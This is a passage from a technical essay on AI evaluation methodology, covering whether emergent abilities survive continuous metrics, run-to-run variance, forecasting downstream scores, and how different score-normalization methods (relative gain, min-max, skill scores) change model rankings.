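### One backbone with several heads

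The same steady improvement in a backbone's features can look different from one task to the next. Suppose a backbone comes in four sizes, with one head that labels cells in a grid and another that estimates the distance to objects. Both heads improve by the same amount with each increase in size, and the distance errors at each size are normally distributed around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.05 m.

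| Size | Cells right | All 20 cells in a scene right | Mean distance error | Error below 0.2 m | Error below 0.45 m | Error below 0.9 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1% | 0.70 m | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 85% | 4% | 0.60 m | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 90% | 12% | 0.50 m | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| 4 | 95% | 36% | 0.40 m | 0% | 84% | 100% |

All three columns score the same predictions, but a reader who saw only one of them could be misled. The 0.2 m column makes it look as if larger backbones don't help with distance, the 0.9 m column as if the smallest backbone had already solved the task, and the 0.45 m column as if the ability appears at the third size. A bigger jump on one task than on another is therefore poor evidence that the features improved more for that task.

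Real backbones also produce tables with one rising column and one flat one. Wang, Petti and colleagues (2026), in *DINOv3 Visual Representations for Blueberry Perception Toward Robotic Harvesting*, froze DINOv3 backbones of four sizes and trained small heads to segment blueberries and to draw boxes around clusters of them. For clusters, they report average precision with a predicted box counted as a match at an IoU of 0.5:

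| Parameters | Fruit segmentation, mIoU (test) | Cluster detection (test) | Cluster detection (validation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 million | 64.8% | 0.00% | 1.17% |
| 29 million | 66.3% | 0.00% | 1.24% |
| 86 million | 68.0% | 0.00% | 1.77% |
| 300 million | 69.3% | 0.00% | 0.75% |

The cutoff and the small test set of 76 images could both hide progress on clusters. But the validation scores are above zero and do not rise steadily, and the largest backbone scores lowest. Wang and colleagues mainly blame the task, because a cluster has no single closed outline and the backbone divides each image into coarse patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Measuring the average overlap between each true cluster and the nearest predicted box would help separate the two explanations. If that overlap rose with backbone size, the cutoff would be hiding an improvement.

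## Do sudden gains remain when the metric is continuous?

Some of them do. Since the 2023 mirage paper, several groups have scored language models by probabilities and losses instead of right and wrong answers, and have still found abrupt changes. What these results imply depends on what someone means by an emergent ability, because researchers use the term for three separate claims:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
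|---|---|
| The curve is sharp | scores that rise abruptly under a continuous metric, with model sizes close enough together to show it |
| The change was unpredictable | forecasts from smaller models that miss the larger model's score |
| The mechanism changed | measurements inside the network that show a new way of computing the answer |

Wei and colleagues defined emergence as a failure of extrapolation, which concerns prediction, while the mirage paper mostly tested whether curves are sharp. A curve can be steep and still predictable. Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute changes accuracy to its square root, so that successive models score 1%, 10%, 32%, 56% and 75%. The score rises from 1% to 32% in two steps, but anyone who knows the rule can calculate the last score from the first. Conversely, a score that drifts up and down by a few points from one model size to the next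 never changes sharply, but there is no way to predict its next value.

### Scores plotted against loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, changed both the metric and the horizontal axis. They compared models by pretraining loss, the average loss per token on the training text, because a small model trained on a lot of text can outperform a larger one trained on less. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese, saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 datasets. Copies with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size.

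On eight of the datasets, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start. The other four were the exam collections MMLU and C-Eval, and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, in English and Chinese. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed gradually, so the slope of the curve changed sharply but the scores did not jump.

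To test the mirage explanation, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the right option began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score is harder to interpret because it was already improving before the threshold. Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement does not count as progress on the task. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors over all four options, and each option is right equally often. A model that always puts 100% on option A therefore scores 1.5 on average, and one that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75. A model can thus halve its error without learning anything about the questions. If 0.75 is the chance level, no model beat chance before the threshold.

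Du and colleagues make the same objection to the mirage paper, in which jumps in multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score. The four tasks in that test have two, two, four and five options. Du and colleagues suspect that the mirage paper divided each score by the number of options. If so, chance is 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16, and only the largest model beats chance. The smooth curves would then mostly show small models becoming less overconfident. The objection is serious, but it depends on a guess about how the mirage paper's scores were calculated.

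A Brier score worse than chance also doesn't prove that a model's accuracy is no better than chance. A model that gives 97% to one option on every question and is right on 40% of them scores 1.15, far worse than the uniform guesser, although chance accuracy is only 25%. The early models in this experiment also had chance-level accuracy, so overconfidence was not hiding much ability there. In general, though, treating every score worse than chance as zero can put a corner in a smooth curve.

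The evidence is weaker for the mathematics problems, because Du and colleagues scored those only by exact match. They also could not look for the threshold in other model families, because the largest Pythia model does no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers did not release intermediate checkpoints. The threshold of 2.2 has no meaning outside this experiment, since loss depends on the training text and the tokenizer.

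### Hundreds of runs at one size

Most scaling studies train one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated the same training many times with different random seeds, which set a network's starting values and the order of its training data.

They began with small transformers and two tasks that test a network on longer problems than it saw in training. In one, the network counts from one number to another, with training sequences of up to 30 numbers and test sequences of 60. In the other, it adds numbers of up to 35 digits in training and 40 digits in the test. For each network size, they trained 250 networks to count and 200 to add.

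At many sizes the results fell into two clusters. Some networks solved most of the longer problems, others solved almost none, and few were in between. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Suppose a failed run scores 2% and a successful one 90%:

| Size | Chance that a run succeeds | Mean of many runs | Most common result | One possible series of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
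| 1 | 5% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 45% | 42% | 2% | 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 64% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 90% | 90% |

The mean rises steadily, but a researcher who trains one network per size has a 65% chance of seeing a single leap from 2% to 90%, which could come at any of the four steps. In about a third of such series, a larger network fails after a smaller one has succeeded. In Zhao and colleagues' counting data, one seed gave a sudden jump and another gave a nearly straight line with the same data and settings.

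To check that exact match had not created the clusters, they also used a continuous counterpart. Exact match fails if a single token is wrong, so for each answer they took the largest loss on any token, and then averaged over answers:

$$\mathrm{error}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_{i}\,\bigl[-\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\bigr],$$

where $X$ is the set of test answers and $x_i$ is the $i$th token of an answer. This score has no cutoff, but the addition networks still formed two clusters.

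Very small networks never learned to add longer numbers, but some runs suddenly began to succeed once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads (the parts that look up earlier tokens) in each layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this size as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at considerably larger sizes, so someone who trained one network of each size would probably have overestimated this minimum.

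Averages over runs can mislead too. In the counting task, mean accuracy first fell and then rose as the networks got wider. The successful runs kept improving, but the mean dipped because the share of runs that succeeded temporarily fell.

### Clusters in larger language models

Training a large language model hundreds of times would be very expensive, so Zhao and colleagues used a substitute. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and trained the whole network further on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. For the smaller model they did this 80 times with each mixture:

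| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | MMLU accuracy of the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | mostly near 0% |
| 10% | one cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| above 20% | all around 25% or more |

With 10% of MMLU questions, the larger model was always at chance or above. The smaller model's clusters also appeared in its log loss on MMLU, a continuous metric. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak, rejected a single cluster at p < 0.001. Log loss also showed clusters among the low-scoring runs that were not visible in accuracy. On ordinary training text, however, the losses of the 80 runs formed one smooth peak.

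Chance accuracy on four-option questions is 25%, so the runs that scored near 0% weren't answering with a valid option. The gap between the clusters therefore mainly reflects whether a model has learned the answer format. Learning the format could also explain part of the MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found, but probably not all of it, because their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format.

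The replaced layers are a further limitation. All 80 runs share the rest of Qwen's original pretraining, and each has to recover from damage that doesn't occur in normal training, so the clusters might partly reflect whether a run recovers. The counting and addition networks don't have this problem, but each trains in a few hours on one processor, and their behaviour may not carry over to large models.

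A third experiment trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", English requires moving the main verb's auxiliary, which gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, which gives an ungrammatical question. Every question in the training data fitted both rules. On sentences where the two rules give different questions, most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0% because they had learned the simpler rule. The three-layer models' scores formed a single cluster around 70%.

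Full-scale pretraining may vary less from run to run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, cites van der Wal and colleagues' comparison of repeated pretraining runs. Abilities generally appeared at similar stages, although a few runs differed substantially. A table with one pretrained backbone per size therefore can't show whether a sudden gain came from the size or from chance variation between runs.

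### Probability on the wrong options

Even when the probability of the right answer rises smoothly, accuracy on multiple-choice questions may not. In their 2024 paper on prediction, Schaeffer and colleagues traced the calculation step by step:

1. The model gives each option a probability as a continuation of the question, out of everything it could write.
2. The scorer ignores everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
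3. The model gets a point if the right option has the highest probability.

The wrong options enter at the second step. If the right option has a probability of 0.4 and the other three have 0.2 each, the answer counts as correct. If one wrong option has 0.5, it counts as wrong. The result can therefore change in either direction while the model's probability for the right answer keeps rising:

| Size | Right option | Strongest wrong option | Other two together | Right option's share | Point |
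|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 38% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 63% | 1 |

In this respect, a multiple-choice question works like a retrieval query with a gallery of four.

Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how closely scores on each question followed training compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. When that probability was rescaled over the listed options, the share fell to 40%. Switching from the rescaled probability to the Brier score changed little, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations further. A continuous metric therefore doesn't restore predictability if it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

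They argue that these fluctuations do not cancel out over a whole benchmark. A forecaster who knows that wrong options receive 10% of the probability on average still can't tell whether a wrong option beats the right one on a particular question. To do that, the forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which might help, but for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varies by several orders of magnitude.

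### How well forecasts have worked

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 language tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues. It tests whether scores follow a straight line after a suitable transformation of the loss, which would make them easy to extrapolate. The fit was close for 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores were noisy, had no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction or rose suddenly. Most of these patterns make scores hard to predict for reasons other than sudden gains.

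The pattern for a task also depended on the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another. This may be partly because the first study used fewer answer options, and accuracy depends heavily on the wrong ones. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, training on one collection of web text looked better than training on another when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Their data came from only two projects, so 39% is not an estimate for language tasks in general.

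A group at Apple had better results by leaving out the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy directly to training compute $C$:

$$-\log Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

Here $Q$ is accuracy, adjusted for chance on multiple-choice tests, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants for each benchmark. With $\alpha$ at about 0.3, this is the square-root rule from the start of the section. It also has the same form as the exact-match formula for long answers, with compute in place of parameters. The curve is S-shaped, so it can look sudden and still be easy to extrapolate.

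The formula, fitted to smaller models, predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the formula, which predicted accuracy directly, was off by 1.5 points on average. Two methods that first predicted the probability of the right answer, then used it to predict accuracy, were off by 4.4 and 4.7 points because errors in the first step carried over into the second.

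Krajewski and colleagues also found that, over whole benchmarks, the Brier score and the log-probability of the right answer tracked accuracy with an R² above 0.95. This suggests that fluctuations in the probability given to wrong options matter less when scores are averaged than Schaeffer and colleagues feared, at least among models trained in the same way.

These forecasts leave out the part of the curve that the emergence debate is about. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They report that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. The formula can predict how a score will rise once it is above chance, but it has not been shown to predict when the score will start to rise. A factor of 6.7 is also less than one order of magnitude.

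Researchers have tried two other ways to get information from models that still fail a task. Barez and colleagues describe work by Snell and colleagues, who fine-tuned small models on the task. Fine-tuning made the ability appear in weaker models, and using more examples made it appear in even weaker ones. From this trend, they could predict whether the ability would appear without fine-tuning in models with up to four times as much compute.

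In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave models an expert's written solution and measured how well they predicted each next token. A model that can't solve a problem may still rank the expert's next step highly. They combined measures such as the rank of the expert's token and the model's uncertainty. Over an 18-fold increase in compute, their forecasts had about half the error of forecasts based on loss or compute. When they ranked 18 models on difficult reasoning tests, the mean correlation with the true order was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary text. No single measure was nearly as good as the combination. Choosing the combination required known scores on other tests, so the method still needs some models that can solve similar problems.

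Poor training of small models can also produce an apparent jump. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied training settings such as the learning rate in models with 4 million to 268 million parameters. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations per size, loss showed no usable trend with size, but with 256 the trend was clear and accurate. Good settings are also rarer in small models. About 8% of combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. If researchers try only a few combinations at every size, the smaller models are more likely to fall short of their best loss, which exaggerates the gain from size. A continuous metric can't correct this, because the small models' loss is itself higher than it would be with better settings.

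### Changes inside the network

Some researchers think emergence should not be judged by the shape of a curve. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that disputes about metrics and loss thresholds miss the more basic question of how simple parts together acquire abilities that none has alone. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) would reserve the word "emergence" for cases where researchers have examined the network structure responsible for an ability, and finds the evidence so far incomplete.

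The clearest case of such a structure comes from small networks that learn modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. They soon answer every training example correctly but stay near chance on new examples for a long time, then improve sharply, a pattern researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues summarise, found that the finished network uses a method based on trigonometric identities. They then measured how much of that method was present earlier in training, and found that this new mechanism had been forming gradually while the test score was still flat. Nobody has shown that these results carry over in detail to the training of large language models.

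Olsson and colleagues found that the language models they studied suddenly got better at using earlier text to predict later text, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. They measured this with a continuous score, the difference between the loss on the 500th token of a text and the loss on the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. These are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, so that after "A B C A B" the model predicts "C". The overall training loss showed only a small bump.

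Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that the mechanism could form more easily. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. This is much stronger evidence of a new mechanism than any curve, because making the mechanism easier to form changed when the ability appeared. However, the individual parts may not have changed suddenly. In a controlled experiment by Singh and colleagues, many attention heads developed this behaviour gradually, and their combined effect produced the sharp improvement.

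## Can scores be rescaled to a common range?

Any set of scores can easily be rescaled to a range from 0 to 1 or expressed as percentage gains, but a shared range doesn't settle how many points on one task should count as much as one point on another. Every method of normalization, which means rescaling scores against reference points so that they can be combined, sets these relative values, usually implicitly.

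An invented example shows how much depends on the method. A baseline and two newer models have these scores:

| | mIoU | Depth RMSE | Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 5 m | 60% |
| Model X | 12% | 4 m | 60% |
| Model Y | 10% | 4 m | 66% |

X and Y improve depth by the same amount. X also gains two points of mIoU, and Y gains six points of recall. If we rescale each metric linearly and average the results, X scores higher than Y only if one point of mIoU counts for more than three points of recall.

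### Fixed ranges

The simplest method leaves percentages as they are and chooses a fixed range for each error. With a cutoff $c$, an error $e$ becomes

$$1-\min\!\left(1,\frac{e}{c}\right),$$

which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for any error of $c$ or more. With a cutoff of 10 m, the depth score is 50% for the baseline and 60% for X and Y. The averages are 44.0% for X and 45.3% for Y, so Y leads, because a point of mIoU counts exactly as much as a point of recall.

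A metre of depth error is worth ten points of mIoU with a 10 m cutoff and five with a 20 m cutoff. If Y's depth error were 4.5 m instead of 4 m, X would lead with the 10 m cutoff and Y with the 20 m cutoff.

The nuScenes detection score (NDS), one of the five scores in the UniLION row, works this way. Half of its weight goes to mAP and the other half to five average errors $e_k$:

$$\mathrm{NDS}=\frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\mathrm{mAP}+\sum_{k=1}^{5}\bigl(1-\min(1,e_k)\bigr)\right].$$

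The errors are in position (metres), size (one minus the IoU of the boxes once they are aligned), heading (radians), speed (metres per second) and attributes such as "parked" or "moving" (one minus accuracy). All have a cutoff of 1. Reducing the position error by 0.1 m, the heading error by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) or the speed error by 0.1 m/s therefore adds the same amount to NDS as raising mAP by two points.

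These rates depend on the units. If the speed error were in kilometres per hour, the cutoff would be 1 km/h, or 0.28 m/s, and many detectors would get no credit for speed. With the actual cutoff of 1 m/s, a detector that reduces its speed error from 3 m/s to 1.2 m/s still gets no credit for speed.

The formula also explains how, in the UniLION comparison, the RWKV version could score 0.9 points lower than the Mamba version on mAP but 0.1 points higher on NDS. The RWKV version's five clipped errors must add up to about 0.055 less, and a speed error 0.055 m/s lower would be enough on its own to account for that.

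### Relative gain over a baseline

Another method expresses each score as a percentage change from a baseline and averages the changes. Researchers who train one network on several tasks at once call this average $\Delta_m$, and their baseline is usually a separate network for each task. If $s_t$ is the model's score on task $t$ and $b_t$ the baseline's, then over $T$ tasks

$$\Delta_m=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}d_t\,\frac{s_t-b_t}{b_t},$$

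where $d_t$ is 1 if higher scores are better and −1 if lower scores are better. The units cancel, so metres and percentages can go into the same average.

The result depends on whether the evaluator counts successes or errors. An mIoU of 10% is also an error rate of 90%, and a recall of 60% is an error rate of 40%. Both descriptions contain the same information, but they put different models first:

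| | mIoU | Depth | Recall@1 | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, counting successes | 20% | 20% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Y, counting successes | 0% | 20% | 10% | 10.0% |
| X, counting errors | 2.2% | 20% | 0% | 7.4% |
| Y, counting errors | 0% | 20% | 15% | 11.7% |

If the evaluator measures gains relative to the baseline's score, one point of mIoU is a tenth of that score and one point of recall is a sixtieth, so the mIoU point counts six times as much. If the evaluator measures reductions relative to the baseline's error instead, one point of mIoU is a ninetieth of that error and one point of recall is a fortieth, so the mIoU point counts less than half as much.

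Relative gain assumes that equal proportional changes are equally valuable, so whether to calculate it from successes or failures depends on what those changes are worth. If a shop earns money each time its search system finds the right product, going from 98% to 99% adds about 1% to its income. If every failure causes an accident, the same change halves the number of accidents.

*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) uses relative gain to compare seven AI coding agents. For each of seven machine learning tasks, an agent gets a simple training script, which serves as the baseline, and has 40 to 120 minutes on one graphics processor to produce a better model. The benchmark compares agents instead of backbones, but it faces the same problem because it mixes accuracy, mIoU, forecasting error and other metrics.

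The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, has an average gain of 30.2% over the baseline, with five runs per task. Image classification alone accounts for 48% of the total gain. The baseline there classifies only 34.3% of images correctly, so raising accuracy to 69.0% counts as a gain of 101%. On a task that predicts forest types from tabular data, the baseline is already 80.6% accurate, so raising accuracy to 97.0% counts as a gain of only 20%. If Kampa and colleagues had measured the reduction in errors instead, the forest task would have contributed more than image classification, with a reduction of 85% against 53%. Both tasks are scored by accuracy, so using the same metric doesn't stop the baseline from affecting how much each task contributes.

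Counting errors instead of successes on the five tasks with success metrics would also swap the ranks of two agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads GPT 5.5 by 29.3% to 28.7% in the published totals, but would trail it by 43.1% to 43.3% if errors were counted. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that the two agents are about equally good. Opus 4.7 ranks first under both methods.

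### From a baseline to a perfect score

Relative gain compares an improvement with the distance from zero to the baseline. A different method uses the distance from the baseline to a perfect score:

$$\tilde s_t=\frac{s_t-b_t}{s_t^{\max}-b_t}.$$

The result is 0 for a model that matches the baseline, 1 for a perfect model and negative for a model worse than the baseline. Because the formula fixes two points on the scale, it gives the same result whether the metric counts successes or errors. For a success metric with a maximum of 1, it equals the share of the baseline's errors that the model removes. In the example, Y therefore leads by 11.7% to 7.4%, as it did when counting errors.

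Benchmarks usually take $b_t$ from a trivial predictor, which deals with the unequal chance levels of different metrics. Stegeman, Philipp and colleagues (2026), in *Designing UNICORN*, apply the formula to 20 medical tasks that involve scans, microscope images and written reports. They set the baseline at the score of a minimal reference model, such as one that always predicts the most common class. Five of the tasks show how the order of the scores changes:

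| Task | Metric | Raw score | Reference | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney abnormality, from reports | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Lesion size, from reports | RSMAPE | 0.90 | 0.758 | 0.60 |
| Lung nodule malignancy, from CT scans | AUROC | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Origin of a tissue sample, from reports | kappa | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Tumour and surrounding tissue, segmentation | Dice | 0.52 | 0.255 | 0.36 |

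AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and the RSMAPE score is based on percentage errors, with a small tolerance. Lesion size has a much higher raw score than tissue origin, but a minimal model already gets 0.758 on lesion size, and after normalization tissue origin scores slightly higher.

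The reference also affects how much a gain on each task adds to the overall average. A rise of 0.01 in AUROC adds twice as much as the same rise in kappa. On the task of extracting prostate measurements from reports, where the reference is 0.767, a rise of 0.01 adds 4.3 times as much as it does in kappa. This weighting makes sense if the tasks are equally important and going from the reference to a perfect score is worth the same on each. A hospital that cares mainly about lung nodules would want different weights.

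A common range also can't remove differences in how a benchmark tests the models. Stegeman and colleagues tested a system that combines several existing models, and it averages 0.63 on the language tasks and 0.22 on the image-only tasks. But the image encoders stay frozen while small heads learn from at most a few dozen labelled cases, whereas the language tasks allow prompting and fine-tuning. Stegeman and colleagues warn readers to consider this when comparing the two averages.

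### Unattainable perfect scores and noisy labels

The formula also assumes that a perfect score means the same thing on every task. Banville, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2026) use it in *NeuralBench* for 36 tasks that involve inferring something from electrical recordings of the brain, such as a person's sleep stage or the sentence they are reading. They note that noise in the recordings makes a perfect score unattainable in practice. A low normalized score on a difficult task could therefore mean that the models are poor or that the recordings contain too little information. To rank the models overall, Banville and colleagues instead average each model's rank across the tasks.

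Suppose that guessing gives an accuracy of 50% on two tasks and a model scores 65% on both. Its normalized score is 0.30 on both. If the best achievable accuracy is 100% on the first task but only 70% on the second, the model has made 30% of the possible progress on the first and 75% on the second. The first task therefore has more room for improvement, but a researcher couldn't tell this from the normalized scores.

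Using a maximum that no model can reach can also change which model leads. In the invented example, suppose that no model could exceed an mIoU of 20%, because the images don't show enough to fill in the hidden parts of the scene. With 20% as the maximum, X's two points would be a fifth of the possible gain instead of a forty-fifth, and X's average would rise to 13.3%, ahead of Y's 11.7%.

Wrong labels have a similar effect. Take a task with two equally common classes, and suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random, independently of the model's mistakes. A model with a true accuracy of $a$ agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is $a(1-\varepsilon)+(1-a)\varepsilon$. After normalization with 0.5 as the baseline and 1 as the maximum, the score is

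$$\tilde s=(2a-1)(1-2\varepsilon).$$

If a tenth of the labels are wrong, every normalized score shrinks by a fifth. A flawless model gets 0.8 instead of 1, and one with a true accuracy of 90% gets 0.64 instead of 0.8. The differences between models shrink by the same factor, so noisy tasks unintentionally influence the overall average less than clean ones.

For regression, independent label noise adds to the squared error. Suppose the depth labels in the example have a typical error of 3 m. The baseline's measured RMSE of 5 m then corresponds to a true error of $\sqrt{25-9}=4$ m, and the 4 m measured for X and Y corresponds to $\sqrt{16-9}\approx2.6$ m. X and Y reduced the true error by 34%, but their normalized score is only 20%. Even a perfect model would have a measured RMSE of 3 m and a score of 40%.

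An evaluator could replace the perfect score with an estimate of the best achievable one. Agreement between human annotators is the usual starting point, but it can underestimate the best achievable score. If two annotators make independent errors of similar size and their ratings correlate at 0.81, a model that predicted the true values perfectly would correlate at 0.90 with either annotator's ratings. Lowering the maximum also magnifies the differences between models' scores, including those due to luck. In the task where accuracy can't exceed 70%, each point would count for 5% of the scale instead of 2%.

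### The worst and best models in a pool

Min-max scaling avoids the need for a perfect score by using results that models have actually achieved. On each task, the worst model in a pool gets 0 and the best gets 1:

$$m_t=\frac{s_t-s_t^{\mathrm{worst}}}{s_t^{\mathrm{best}}-s_t^{\mathrm{worst}}}.$$

This works for any metric, including errors with no upper limit, and gives the same result for successes and errors. It assumes that the distance between the worst and best models is equally important on every task. That distance depends on which models are in the pool, so adding a weak one can change the order of the others:

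| Pool | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, X and Y | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| The same, plus a model with mIoU 2%, depth error 5 m, recall 58% | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| The same three, plus a model with mIoU 9.5%, depth error 5 m, recall 20% | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The predictions of X and Y don't change across the three rows. The first weak model widens the mIoU range from 2 points to 10, so X's 2-point advantage covers only a fifth of it. The second widens the recall range from 6 points to 46, so Y's 6-point advantage covers only about 13% of it.

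*GEO-Bench-2* (Simumba, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) uses min-max scaling to compare 14 pretrained backbones on 19 datasets of satellite and aerial images. The researchers published the worst and best result for each dataset, and anyone who submits a new model should reuse those values. A new model therefore can't change the order of the existing ones, though its own score could fall below 0 or rise above 1. After rescaling, the researchers take the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so one unusual dataset has less influence on the overall score.

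The original pool of models still determines how much a difference in raw scores counts on each dataset. Two of these models are ResNet-50 networks, the smallest in the comparison, and one or the other comes last in each of the nine groups of tasks, so they probably set the zero point on many datasets. Where a ResNet-50 does especially badly, the differences between the leading backbones take up less of the scale.

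Min-max scaling can also make trivial differences look large. If every model scores between 98.0% and 98.5%, scaling stretches that half-point difference across the whole range. Simumba and colleagues reduce this risk by leaving out datasets that don't separate strong models from weak ones, such as EuroSAT, a set of satellite images on which most well-trained models exceed 98%.

All the methods so far are linear once the reference points are fixed. For X and Y, the whole disagreement between them is therefore about one number:

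| Scale | Points of recall that equal one point of mIoU | Ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline to perfect score | 0.44 | Y |
| Min-max with the first weak model | 0.8 | Y |
| Fixed range, 0 to 100% | 1 | Y |
| Min-max with three models | 3 | tie |
| Relative gain, counting successes | 6 | X |
| Min-max with the second weak model | 18.4 | X |

The rates differ by a factor of about 40. Few people who use both tasks would find such different rates equally acceptable, but none of the methods involves asking them which they prefer.

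### Skill scores and the geometric mean

As in forecasting, the choice of baseline can change the ranking when an evaluator uses an arithmetic mean. If the baseline in the example had a recall of 24% instead of 60%, the mean gain, counting successes, would be 63.3% for X and 65.0% for Y, so Y would overtake X.

Skill scores avoid this because they use the geometric mean. Let $A_X$ and $A_Y$ be the geometric means of the two models' errors relative to a baseline with errors $E_{tb}$. Dividing one by the other cancels the baseline on every task:

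$$\frac{A_X}{A_Y}=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{E_{tX}/E_{tb}}{E_{tY}/E_{tb}}\right)^{1/T}=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{E_{tX}}{E_{tY}}\right)^{1/T}.$$

Fleming and Wallace made this argument about computers in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986). Engineers often divided a computer's running time on each test program by a reference machine's time, then took the arithmetic mean of the ratios. With this method, the choice of reference machine could change which computer ranked first.

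The geometric mean doesn't remove the choice between successes and errors. To count successes, an evaluator can multiply the ratios of mIoU and recall to the baseline's, along with the inverse ratio for depth error. To count errors, the evaluator subtracts mIoU and recall from 100% first:

| | Gain, counting successes | Skill score, counting errors |
|---|---|---|
| X | $\sqrt[3]{1.2\times1.25\times1}-1=14.5\%$ | $1-\sqrt[3]{0.978\times0.8\times1}=7.9\%$ |
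| Y | $\sqrt[3]{1\times1.25\times1.1}-1=11.2\%$ | $1-\sqrt[3]{1\times0.8\times0.85}=12.1\%$ |

X leads in the first column and Y in the second, whichever baseline is used. Replacing $s$ with $1-s$ changes the ratio between the two models' scores, which changing the baseline does not. For example, X's mIoU is 1.2 times Y's, but its error rate is 0.98 times Y's.

*OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) extends the skill score beyond forecasting. Its benchmark uses recordings from phones and watches for three kinds of task: predicting 32 facts about people's health and habits, filling gaps in the recordings, and forecasting the next day. The prediction tasks use correlation and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), for which higher is better, so the benchmark subtracts each score from 1 to get an error. The skill score is then one minus the geometric mean of the error ratios,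 as in forecasting, with each ratio clipped to between 0.01 and 100. The best model on the prediction tasks is a pretrained network called LSM-2, with a skill score of 16.5% relative to a linear model.

The meaning of the 16.5% figure depends on the metric, so it can't simply be read as 16.5% fewer mistakes. For example, when a correlation rises from 0.40 to 0.50, two reasonable definitions of error give different reductions for the same predictions. One minus the correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.50, or by 17%. One minus the squared correlation, which is the share of variance that a straight-line fit leaves unexplained, falls from 0.84 to 0.75, or by 11%.

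Counting errors also gives very low scores little influence. For a rare disease, doubling the AUPRC from 0.02 to 0.04 reduces the error by only 2%. When Schuetz and colleagues left out four conditions that affect fewer than 2% of the people in the test set, the models stayed in the same order and every skill score changed by less than a point. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on these four conditions, but the result also suggests that progress on rare conditions would barely change the total.

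In another check, they recalculated the results with three references and three sets of clipping limits for each kind of task. The best model and the top three were the same in all 27 combinations. Without clipping, the choice of reference could not have affected the order, so this was mainly a test of the clipping. Replacing AUPRC with AUROC on the 13 yes-or-no outcomes was a stricter test. It moved skill scores by up to 8.45 points and changed the order slightly, though the top three were still the same models.

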